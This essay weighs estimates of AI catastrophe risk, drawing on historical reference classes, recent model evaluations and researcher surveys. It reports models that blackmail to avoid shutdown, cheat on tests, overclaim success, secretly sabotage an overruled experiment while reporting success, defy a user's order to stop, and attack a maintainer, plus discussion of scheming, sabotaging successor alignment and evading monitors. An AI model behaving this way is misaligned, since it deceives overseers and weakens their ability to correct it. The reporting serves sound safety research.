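Suppose every dangerous invention has a 1% chance of killing everyone on each of 1,000 planets, and a 20% chance on each of another 1,000. After nine such inventions, civilization survives on about 914 of the safer planets and 134 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all 1,048 surviving planets report the same record of nine threatening inventions and no extinction.

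The survivors could reason in two ways. About 87% of them live on the safer planets, so someone who started with a 50% chance of being on a safer planet might treat being alive as evidence and raise that to 87%. Or they might reason that they could only ever have found themselves alive, so the clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and they should stay at 50%. The Beta calculation assumes the first, more reassuring view without justification.

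Freitas-Groff raises the problem mainly for natural dangers. Observers tend to be in places where long-running risks, such as asteroids, have been low, but we can infer little from this about dangers that people have only just created. Recent threats such as nuclear war distort the record less because they haven't had long to remove potential observers.

People can partly check for this distortion by looking at other species. Freitas-Groff lists estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which the time that *Homo sapiens* has survived suggests a natural extinction risk of about 2.5 in a million per year. The figure is 5 in a million for Neanderthals and 0.6 in a million for *Homo erectus*, both extinct, and about 1 in a million for a typical mammal species. These numbers are close enough to suggest that the natural risk to humans isn't far larger than their survival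 implies. Nobody can check technological risk in a similar way, because nobody has observed other civilizations inventing things.

The survivor problem is also much smaller for a catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. They could still record it, so the fact that no technology has done this to all of humanity is ordinary evidence.

### Evolution as a training process

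Pessimists often rely on one historical case, human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but few people now try to have as many descendants as possible. They want things like sex, sweet food and affection, which used to lead to descendants fairly reliably. Once people invented contraception, they could satisfy many of those desires without having children.

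Yudkowsky and Soares use this history to support their claim that training will give AI unintended goals. As *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) summarizes their comparison, it will be hard to predict what a trained AI does once it has more power, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would come to enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails.

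The human case proves that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another, but it can't show how often this happens. If we treat it as a reference class with one member and one failure, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives a 75% chance of failure next time, but almost any result is possible with a sample of one.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. In their view, evolution is therefore like training a procedure that later trains a network, and odd results from such a process are unsurprising. They think human learning is a closer parallel. For example, a child raised where everyone considers lending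 money at interest immoral will very probably come to agree.

This replaces one reference class with another, which changes the estimate a lot. If, say, 90 of 100 people who grow up in such a culture adopt its view of lending, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives a failure rate of about 10% instead of 75%.

The objection about the genome considerably weakens any attempt to estimate the probability of catastrophe from human evolution. But the proposed replacement, a comparison with how children learn from their culture, has weaknesses too. Evolution has already equipped children's brains to care about approval, fairness and the people around them. An AI doesn't start with those drives, so the same lessons might affect it differently. Children also learn to hide things from the adults who reward and punish them.

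Another objection is that natural selection never had one fixed target. The traits that help an animal leave descendants change with its surroundings and competitors, whereas a network that learns from labeled examples has the same target throughout. But developers now also train AI systems to act in changing environments, sometimes alongside other AI systems, which reduces this difference.

People also use human evolution to argue about the speed of AI progress. Human abilities grew greatly in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, and some researchers expect a similar "sharp left turn" in which an AI begins to gain abilities much faster than training can add them. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. For most of evolutionary history, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when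 it died. Humans began to pass on what they learned, so knowledge built up over generations. AI training has never discarded its results in this way, so it has no such loss to eliminate.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would eliminate nearly every argument from a reference class, because any past event has a particular mechanism, and people who understand it well enough can always find some way in which AI differs. In a discussion of the *Response*, Pope defends the standard with an imaginary car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. The explosions of its cars are not evidence that other manufacturers' cars will explode, because other manufacturers don't use landmines.

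Pope's rule is the better one for deciding how much a case should count, but it requires only a shared cause, not an identical history. One argument from evolution meets that requirement, since evolution and AI training both select for behavior while leaving the underlying motives open. The other depends on a sudden ability to preserve knowledge, which is much harder to find in AI.

### AI as a normal technology

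In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" despite their enormous effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species. They use history to describe what they regard as the median outcome, in which AI changes society over decades and people stay in control. They don't calculate a probability of catastrophe because they think AI has no useful reference class for doing so.

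"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from adoption by people and organizations. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity, partly because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. On this view, if AI spreads slowly through important work, people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

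Narayanan and Kapoor also use precedents to assess the fear that competition will make companies careless. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners on safety until regulation made them pay for the harm. Self-driving car companies with better safety records, however, have tended to do better in the market. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit, while the more cautious Waymo became the leader in safety. They acknowledge that social media is a less comforting precedent, because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators responded slowly. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

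Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misaligned goals. If a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. This argument is persuasive for a system that fails openly, but less so for one that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, expect developers to treat deception as an engineering problem and to use AI to help detect it.

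Barnett and colleagues rely on a similar precedent. Cars, planes and electricity became safer because people used early versions, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method will fail with superhuman AI, because the first failure that matters will leave nobody to fix it. Barnett and colleagues doubt there will be such a sharp boundary. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can still learn from failures.

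Past technologies support this only if the failures in that middle stage resemble the later, more dangerous ones. An early airplane crash teaches engineers about later airplanes because metal behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but an AI system might behave differently when it predicts that misbehavior will go undetected.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. A speculative risk can still be large, and that 2% is higher than many of the extinction estimates that Freitas-Groff collected. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the AI Futures blog, disputes that people can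 set such risks aside, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

Slow adoption also offers less protection if the danger begins inside an AI company. A system that escaped and copied itself could cause harm before hospitals and banks adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this possibility but treat it as a form of misalignment, so their reassurance here depends much more on their views about control than on the history of electricity.

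Unlike many historical comparisons, *AI as Normal Technology* makes predictions. It predicts that AI won't become meaningfully better than people working with AI assistance, and proposes testing this on forecasting and persuasion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply published a year later, argues that the predictions about both have already failed or soon will. If they do fail, that would weaken the case for expecting people to stay in control, but it wouldn't refute the evidence that institutions change slowly.

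By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had developed the comparison in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They describe advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects. For instance, if AI discovered new drugs much faster, companies would still have to run clinical trials that take years. They want to find out whether those trials could safely be faster, while others only point out the delay.

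Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could make it unlike earlier technologies such as electricity, which did not improve themselves. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, so their view could change with the results.

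Someone could accept everything these essays say about the most likely future and still give catastrophe a 10% probability. A median outcome leaves a 50% chance that things go worse.

### What makes one comparison better than another

Choosing a reference class often amounts to choosing a prior. In the table of six classes, the average for newly dominant species is more than 1,200 times the average for known extinction threats. People who see AI as a new kind of agent will naturally choose the species class, while those who see it as one more alarming possibility will choose the threats class. Both can then present their number as a lesson from history, though most of their disagreement comes from the choice of class.

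Critics call arguing from historical comparisons "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its own favorite examples. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many comparisons to choose from but thinks they are still informative, because they show what a person has to believe to reach a given probability of extinction. Only the fate of large animals after humans arrived gives a probability well above the low tens of percent. Anyone who claims historical support for an estimate of 60% is therefore relying on that one case, and has to explain why AI will resemble humans more than other clever animals or earlier inventions.

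A reference class of past cases is easier to defend if it includes the cases where nothing happened as well as the memorable disasters, and if it is defined clearly enough that another person would count roughly the same cases. It also helps if people choose the class before they know what estimate it will produce. Most importantly, the past cases should share whatever is supposed to cause the outcome in the new one.

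Differences between cases in the same class can help identify the cause. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of large animals went extinct, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Climate and other conditions also differed between continents, but the pattern suggests that a newcomer does more damage when others have had no time to adapt. This is probably more useful for thinking about AI than the overall extinction rate, because people can observe, and perhaps influence, how suddenly AI becomes more capable.

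People who can't decide between two classes can give weight to both and adjust the weights as evidence arrives. Suppose they give equal weight to newly dominant species, at 6.7%, and to individual past inventions, at 0.6%. Their overall estimate is about 3.7%. If they then find evidence that is three times as likely if AI resembles past inventions as if AI resembles a new species, the weights become 75% for inventions and 25% for species, and the estimate falls to 2.1%. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would instead raise it to 5.2%.

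## What tests and use of current models show

Existing AI systems are the closest thing researchers have to future ones. Researchers can put a model in a staged situation, read the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and compare one version with the next. Between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, evidence of this kind made some well-informed people much less worried about AI, while others repeated or strengthened their warnings.

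### Why some researchers became more hopeful

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or finished tasks. In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to come from RL alone. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about people. Leading researchers were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Pretraining largely answered that question, because models learned from human writing what people mean by words like "helpful" and "harmless".

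This success removes one obstacle, but it was likely even if alignment is hard, since Yudkowsky also expects very intelligent AIs to understand human values.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher who had worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in November 2025 that alignment was basically happening by default. He left his job the next month because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The classic theory predicts that models will cheat more and develop aims of their own as developers reward them more strongly for results. Garriga-Alonso instead saw models follow instructions better as they got smarter and went through more and more reinforcement learning.

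Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment in which a model played a stock trader with an illegal tip about a merger. Its managers pressured it to make money, and it used the tip. When the researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged such behavior, the rate fell to almost 0%, and when the instructions strongly encouraged it, the rate rose to almost 100%. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been guessing what its bosses wanted. He also cites an experiment that rewarded a model for passing a lie detector that read its internal activity. The share of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

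A model that aims only to do what people ask would respond this way, but so would a schemer that knew it was being watched. Garriga-Alonso's best evidence is therefore the models' written reasoning. He argued that the models of 2025 weren't capable enough to hide a plot there, and nobody had found one planning a takeover. If such plans had a 90% chance of showing up, finding none would be ten times as likely when the models had no such plans as when they did. Evan Hubinger, who disagrees with him about the future, also told him that he doesn't think current models are secretly very misaligned.

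Garriga-Alonso later added a note calling one of his side arguments naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post."

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, went from worry to optimism within a year. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls that the first models with heavy RL training alarmed him. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 he wrote a worried internal memo that he now says "didn't age well".

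He changed his mind largely because of automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to get the tested model to misbehave and another grades the result. The first system might, for instance, tell the model that it will be shut down unless it harms someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. After Anthropic added some training against blackmail and similar behavior, the rate of such behavior in its tests fell to essentially zero.

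Models might have scored well only because they had learned to recognize tests. Anthropic found that one set of training data was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test, and removed that data. The finished model suspected tests less often and also misbehaved less. This was not a controlled experiment, but the result is considerably more likely if the improvement was real, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test should have behaved worse as it became less suspicious.

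The better scores themselves are weaker evidence about the future. Anthropic could train away the blackmail because it could see it happening. It would probably have managed that even if alignment becomes hard once people can no longer see what is wrong.

### How David Dalrymple went from 40–50% to under 5%

Until 2026, Dalrymple ran a British government research program on getting safe results from untrusted AI systems. In January 2026, he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he gave a p(doom) of less than 5%. By Bayes' rule, moving from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of his two ranges, requires evidence that is about twelve times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will.

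Much of his evidence comes from questioning models himself. AlphaGo Zero had persuaded him that a machine could become very capable without becoming any wiser. He has questioned each new generation of models to find out whether they were becoming wise, and until 2025 he thought they weren't. Then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to impress him. In *Dialogue*, a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour, he says that what he has seen in recent models is "vastly more likely" if being superhuman at everything includes being superhuman at morality.

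Alfour replies that models lie to him regularly and give contradictory answers depending on how people ask. He also thinks people tend to get answers that match their own psychology. If he is right, Dalrymple would have had much the same conversations whether or not the models had learned anything true about ethics, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. The interview's introduction, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the host's request, contains the same objection. A model that agrees with Dalrymple may have learned something real about goodness, or may be reflecting what wise-sounding people approve of.

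Dalrymple admits that he "can't even transfer the evidence" to anyone else, so his conversations give other people little reason to update twelvefold. He also has an argument that others can check, based on an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code and it began to praise Hitler when asked about politicians. Dalrymple infers that good and bad traits are linked inside a model, so that training any virtue moves its whole character toward good. He adds that a misaligned model would then show its misalignment openly, as o3 did, and customers wouldn't want it.

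The experiment fits the pessimists' view about equally well. If traits are tied together, a little bad training can also spoil a model's whole character. Hubinger's November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes models that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat during reinforcement learning.

Dalrymple's figure also depends heavily on what he counts as doom. He considers it "one hundred percent inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power, but doesn't think this is necessarily bad. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue with a teacher who writes as Vals, he calls lasting control by recognizably human systems an "anti-goal". If catastrophe included a permanent loss of human control, his estimate might be closer to 100% than to 5%.

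### The same models on harder work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about some of the models that had encouraged Leike. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult projects. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and on the hardest tasks quite commonly cheated without making that clear. When Greenblatt had another copy of the model review the work, the reviewer sometimes believed a write-up that falsely claimed success. He would consider a human colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest".

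Leike and Greenblatt can both be right, because Leike's audits test whether a model does something terrible when an examiner gives it the chance, while Greenblatt was looking at everyday honesty on work that is hard to check. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded these models for looking successful, because the graders couldn't always tell whether a hard task had gone well. He doesn't think the models have coherent hidden goals. He also says he pushes models closer to their limits than most users do.

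Other evidence supports his factual claims. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks, even though it was told to report any task that couldn't be done. In a comment on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to its mood but not to any of its particular claims.

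Someone who thinks alignment is hard would expect models to behave well only as far as people can check their behavior. But this pattern could also come from careless grading that companies will soon fix, so it is only moderate evidence for pessimism.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) set out to find failures. They tested models from six companies in invented workplaces simulated by an AI auditor. In one scenario, the model is the main research agent on a project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models, and another AI sorted the 240 transcripts.

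| Model | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered but told the team |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 runs | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| The other ten | 0 of 200 | up to 13 of 20 each |

In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that openly canceling the experiment would alert the team, so it changed the experiment to have no effect and reported a normal success. It disclosed this only after the project leader asked directly. Garriga-Alonso's explanation of the stock trader doesn't fit this case, because the leader had made the decision clear and the model wasn't guessing what anyone wanted. The model overrode that decision because of its own view about the welfare of AI systems, which is misalignment even though it wasn't an attempt to gain power.

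Ten models never secretly interfered, which is encouraging, but a model that does so one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without interfering. Lynch and colleagues refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models. Gemini wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there are too few runs to conclude much from that difference.

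In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a startup founder who had quietly paid himself $35,000 before closing the company. In one run, it removed the payment from the company's records when he asked, but later refused to rewrite the board minutes. In a second, it refused to send investors the misleading figures. In a third, it sent them, then warned the investors without telling the founder, who had already told it to stop acting. A model with a settled hidden goal would probably be more consistent, so this looks more like poor judgment about when to obey.

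A determined search would probably find some failures whether alignment is easy or hard, so how common failures are and how easily developers can remove them is better evidence than the fact that some exist. Lynch and colleagues mention that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the older blackmail scenarios, which agrees with Leike. They also describe an incident outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer on a software project rejected code from an autonomous AI agent and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. One such case shows that this can happen in real use, but not that it is common.

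### Why Hubinger still expects trouble

Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, accepts much of the optimists' evidence. He writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want, he'd probably pick Claude. But he worries that researchers haven't yet encountered the problems that made them expect alignment to be hard.

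In early 2024 he gave a talk about three ways that training might produce misaligned models, with a probability that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | Situation in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Hardly any sign of it, so he lowered the estimate to 1–5% |
| RL brings out a bad character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but researchers could easily see it |
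| RL on long tasks in the real world produces an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Developers had done little training of this kind |

The best news is about pretraining, which he had always thought the smallest of the three dangers. If the three were independent, the midpoints of his 2024 estimates would give a 37% chance that at least one proves catastrophic. His new estimate for pretraining lowers that only to 34%.

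On the second danger, Hubinger points out that misaligned models have so far written out their bad intentions, and that blackmail looks like something a model learned from villains in fiction. A more capable model could imitate a more capable villain, who would hide such intentions better. Garriga-Alonso replies that human writing contains no examples of real superintelligence, so a model asked to imitate one would mostly just sound clever. Hubinger accepts that a full imitation would take a great deal of training, but he expects companies to do a lot of it.

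The third danger worries him most. An AI that runs a business for years earns more if it gathers money and influence and avoids being shut down, so rewarding it for profit also rewards those habits. With enough of this training, a model might turn into an agent with long-term goals of its own. Most such agents would have a reason to scheme, and a scheming model would show no bad behavior for training to correct. Garriga-Alonso objected that this argument considers all possible agents, but developers start from models that have absorbed human ideas about goodness, and they can inspect those models' reasoning and internal activity as well as their results.

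Hubinger gives Vending-Bench, in which an AI runs a simulated business for profit, as an example of the kind of task he has in mind. The host of The Cognitive Revolution says that Claude has played ruthlessly in such simulations, while OpenAI's models made somewhat less money and didn't lie to suppliers. That looks like an early sign of Hubinger's third danger, but Dalrymple has another explanation. During RL, Anthropic tells Claude that it is in a test and that breaking the rules is helpful, so that cheating there won't spoil its character elsewhere. Dalrymple suspects that Claude has learned to treat any simulation as a game. He can't prove this, but if he is right, the ruthlessness should disappear when Claude believes its customers are real, which the other explanation doesn't predict.

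### Does good behavior in weaker models carry over?

Leike says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* says its author trusts current models largely because they are too weak to seize power if they tried.

Models have improved a lot since Leike wrote that in January 2026, and in some fields, notably mathematics, they now do things that human experts couldn't. This hasn't fully ended easy mode, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Work that is beyond people and also impossible to check is harder, such as judging whether a plan for controlling the next AI is sound. Leike reports that his team made little progress in 2025 on training models for tasks that are hard to grade.

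Alignment could be hard because of trouble that would already be visible in current models, or because of trouble that begins only when models become too capable for their overseers to supervise. People who ask whether good behavior is evidence that alignment is easy often treat these as a single possibility. The table uses invented numbers to show how the same good behavior affects the probability of each.

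| Possibility | Before | Chance of seeing mostly good behavior now | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment stays easy | 40% | 90% | 57% |
| Hard, with trouble already visible | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Hard, with trouble only in stronger models | 30% | 80% | 38% |

Good behavior should make this person more hopeful, because the total chance that alignment is hard falls from 60% to 43%. But the chance of late trouble rises from 30% to 38%, because early trouble is now much less likely and some of its probability shifts to late trouble. Leike's relief and Hubinger's continued worry are both reasonable responses to evidence like this. Current behavior is only weak evidence for telling the first row from the third, which is a weaker claim than the formal one that no such evidence could ever distinguish them.

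The optimists propose to get around this problem by having each generation of models help align a slightly smarter one, so that nobody has to jump straight from today's models to a superintelligence. Garriga-Alonso compares this to a proof by induction, in which Claude 3 Opus is the first case. He cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, successfully supervised a stronger misaligned model. Leike similarly wants to build a trustworthy model that is as good as people at alignment research, and let it work out how to align its successors. People could still follow its work because it would be in their own field.

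The plan is the best reason to think that current results will carry over, but every step has to be very reliable. If each generation has a 98% chance of passing on good values, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 82%. At 99.9% each, it is 99%. Hubinger thinks later steps may be harder because he sees AI progress as exponential, with a growing gap between each model and the next. A commenter who had worked on a broad index of AI benchmark scores replied that the index has risen in roughly a straight line. Neither measure shows how hard it is for one model to oversee the next.

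Hubinger's main fear is sabotage. If people used a misaligned model to design its successor, the model could pass on its own aims and wait, without needing to take over the world itself. Garriga-Alonso thinks researchers would notice the sabotage in the model's written reasoning. Hubinger answers that spoiling an experiment may take very little reasoning, perhaps no more than reversing the sign of a number.

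Dalrymple would rely on groups of AIs that check one another. Suppose each of 20 systems has a one in 1,000 chance of acting against its users on a given day. If their failures are independent, a majority will practically never do so on the same day. If the 20 are copies of one model and a shared flaw makes them all fail together, the chance of a majority failing is one in 1,000 per day, or about 31% over a year. A commenter on Leike's essay raised the same concern about automated research, where closely related models might all make the same subtle mistake. Dalrymple wants the members of a group to have different instructions and preferably different underlying models.

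Some evidence suggests that models can supervise each other. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that AI has already passed the point where human supervision alone could keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. This is possible because models rarely scheme or collude, so developers can use some of them to monitor others. The finding is more informative than another good score on an old test because it is one of the few about a limit that people feared and models have now passed. The essay still concludes that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. For example, if models fail half as often but people give them four times as much dangerous work, the expected harm doubles.

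### Risk that depends on how hard people try

Current models behave well partly because people have worked to make them do so. Garriga-Alonso told Hubinger that if everyone working on alignment quit, "we'd be in terrible shape". So by "default" he means what happens if companies keep up their present efforts. Leike found that simple changes to training had large effects, but he adds that such changes can make behavior worse as well as better, and that an evil version of Claude would be "pretty easy" to make.

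Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over depends on how much political will there is to prevent it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations, and his estimate rises from 7% in the one with the most political will to 75% in the one with the least. In the best situation, governments cooperate and spend about ten years on a slow, careful transition to advanced AI. In the middle one, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on safety. In the worst, hardly anyone in charge cares about the risk.

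On this view, the tests can't produce one estimate of the risk for everyone, because the risk depends on which situation people end up in. Someone who gives each extreme a 50% chance would estimate the risk at 41%, and they couldn't learn much from any experiment on a model about whether governments will cooperate.

This also explains why warnings grew louder in September 2026 while many test results were improving. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, Hubinger publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade and wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that he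 also called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

His 2024 estimates concerned catastrophic problems in general and had no ten-year limit, so his figure doesn't show that he had become more pessimistic. Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, does seem to have changed his view. He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

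### Predictions that failed

The past few years have been harder for pessimists to explain. Some expected AI to pass through the range of human ability almost at once, leaving a single chance to get alignment right. Instead, developers have released many models of roughly human ability and learned from the models' failures. Garriga-Alonso adds that the classic theory predicted capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly, whereas language models mostly behave like the people whose writing they learned from. Transformer reports that even Greenblatt has found that basic methods for overseeing stronger models work better than he expected.

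These failed predictions should lower confidence in the theory behind them. They matter less for Hubinger's version, in which ruthlessness comes from long training on real-world tasks. He had already argued in early 2023 that pretraining alone would probably be safe.

The optimists have been wrong too. As a young man, Dalrymple believed that very intelligent machines would naturally be wise, until AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. He later hoped that each new model would be wiser than the last, but he considers Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 "steps in the wrong direction". Garriga-Alonso thought that models stop misbehaving once they know what people want, which Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage contradicts. He also thought that every release reduces cheating, which looks too simple given Greenblatt's experience.

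Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the overselling and cheating he described will be much rarer on the kind of work he does, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost gone. But he thinks similar behavior will very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result. If it disappeared there too, that would be strong evidence that alignment is easy rather than hard, provided that researchers had found a reliable way to check for it.

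## What surveys and forecasting tournaments report

Leike, Greenblatt and Hubinger have all studied current models closely and still disagree about what to expect. Researchers have also collected the views of much larger groups, and the results depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

### How AI researchers answered in 2023

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, they emailed about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. The survey received 2,778 replies, from 15% of those the emails reached.

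Nearly all respondents answered two questions about extinction or something similarly bad. In one, they assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The other had three versions, and each respondent saw one at random.

| Outcome in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
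|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction (one of five options) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the outcome in the third row can't be more likely than the one in the first, yet its median is twice as high. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to picture. The fourth row should be at least as high as the first, because it also covers other terrible outcomes and assumes that very capable AI exists, but its mean is only slightly more than half as high. Respondents had to divide 100%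 among five options, which may have lowered those answers.

Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every occupation rather than every task, the 50% date was 2116, even though an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

In the most extreme case, from another study that Grace and colleagues mention as a warning, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Katja Grace, who leads the AI researcher survey, doubts that this effect explains the survey's results. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who means 0.0001%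 and wants to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. This is a good defense of the median, but it helps less in interpreting the many answers of 0% and 1%, which she agrees might be better written as tiny fractions of a percent.

The mean in the first row (16.2%) is well above the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Ten people who answered 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 79% would produce this median and mean. If the last person switched to 100%, the median would stay at 5% but the mean would rise to 18.3%. A journalist could accurately report either number as what AI researchers think. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean suits someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, because it allows for a one-in-ten chance that the person who said 79% is right.

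Many respondents held mixed views, which neither number shows. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". Researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in November 2026, so the standard figures on expert opinion date from before AI agents could finish a day's programming work.

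### Who chooses to answer

Critics of the survey suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts, the group that runs it, has fairly strong evidence that this didn't produce the 5% median. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

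The mean is less reliable because it depends heavily on the highest answers. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest, so if the survey attracted too many of them, the mean would rise more than the median. Career choice could have the opposite effect, since people who think AI will probably kill everyone may choose not to build it.

A much more self-selected audience gave much higher estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. Before the talk, the median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. Afterward it was about 70%. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely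 unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but most of the gap must come from who chose to attend. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

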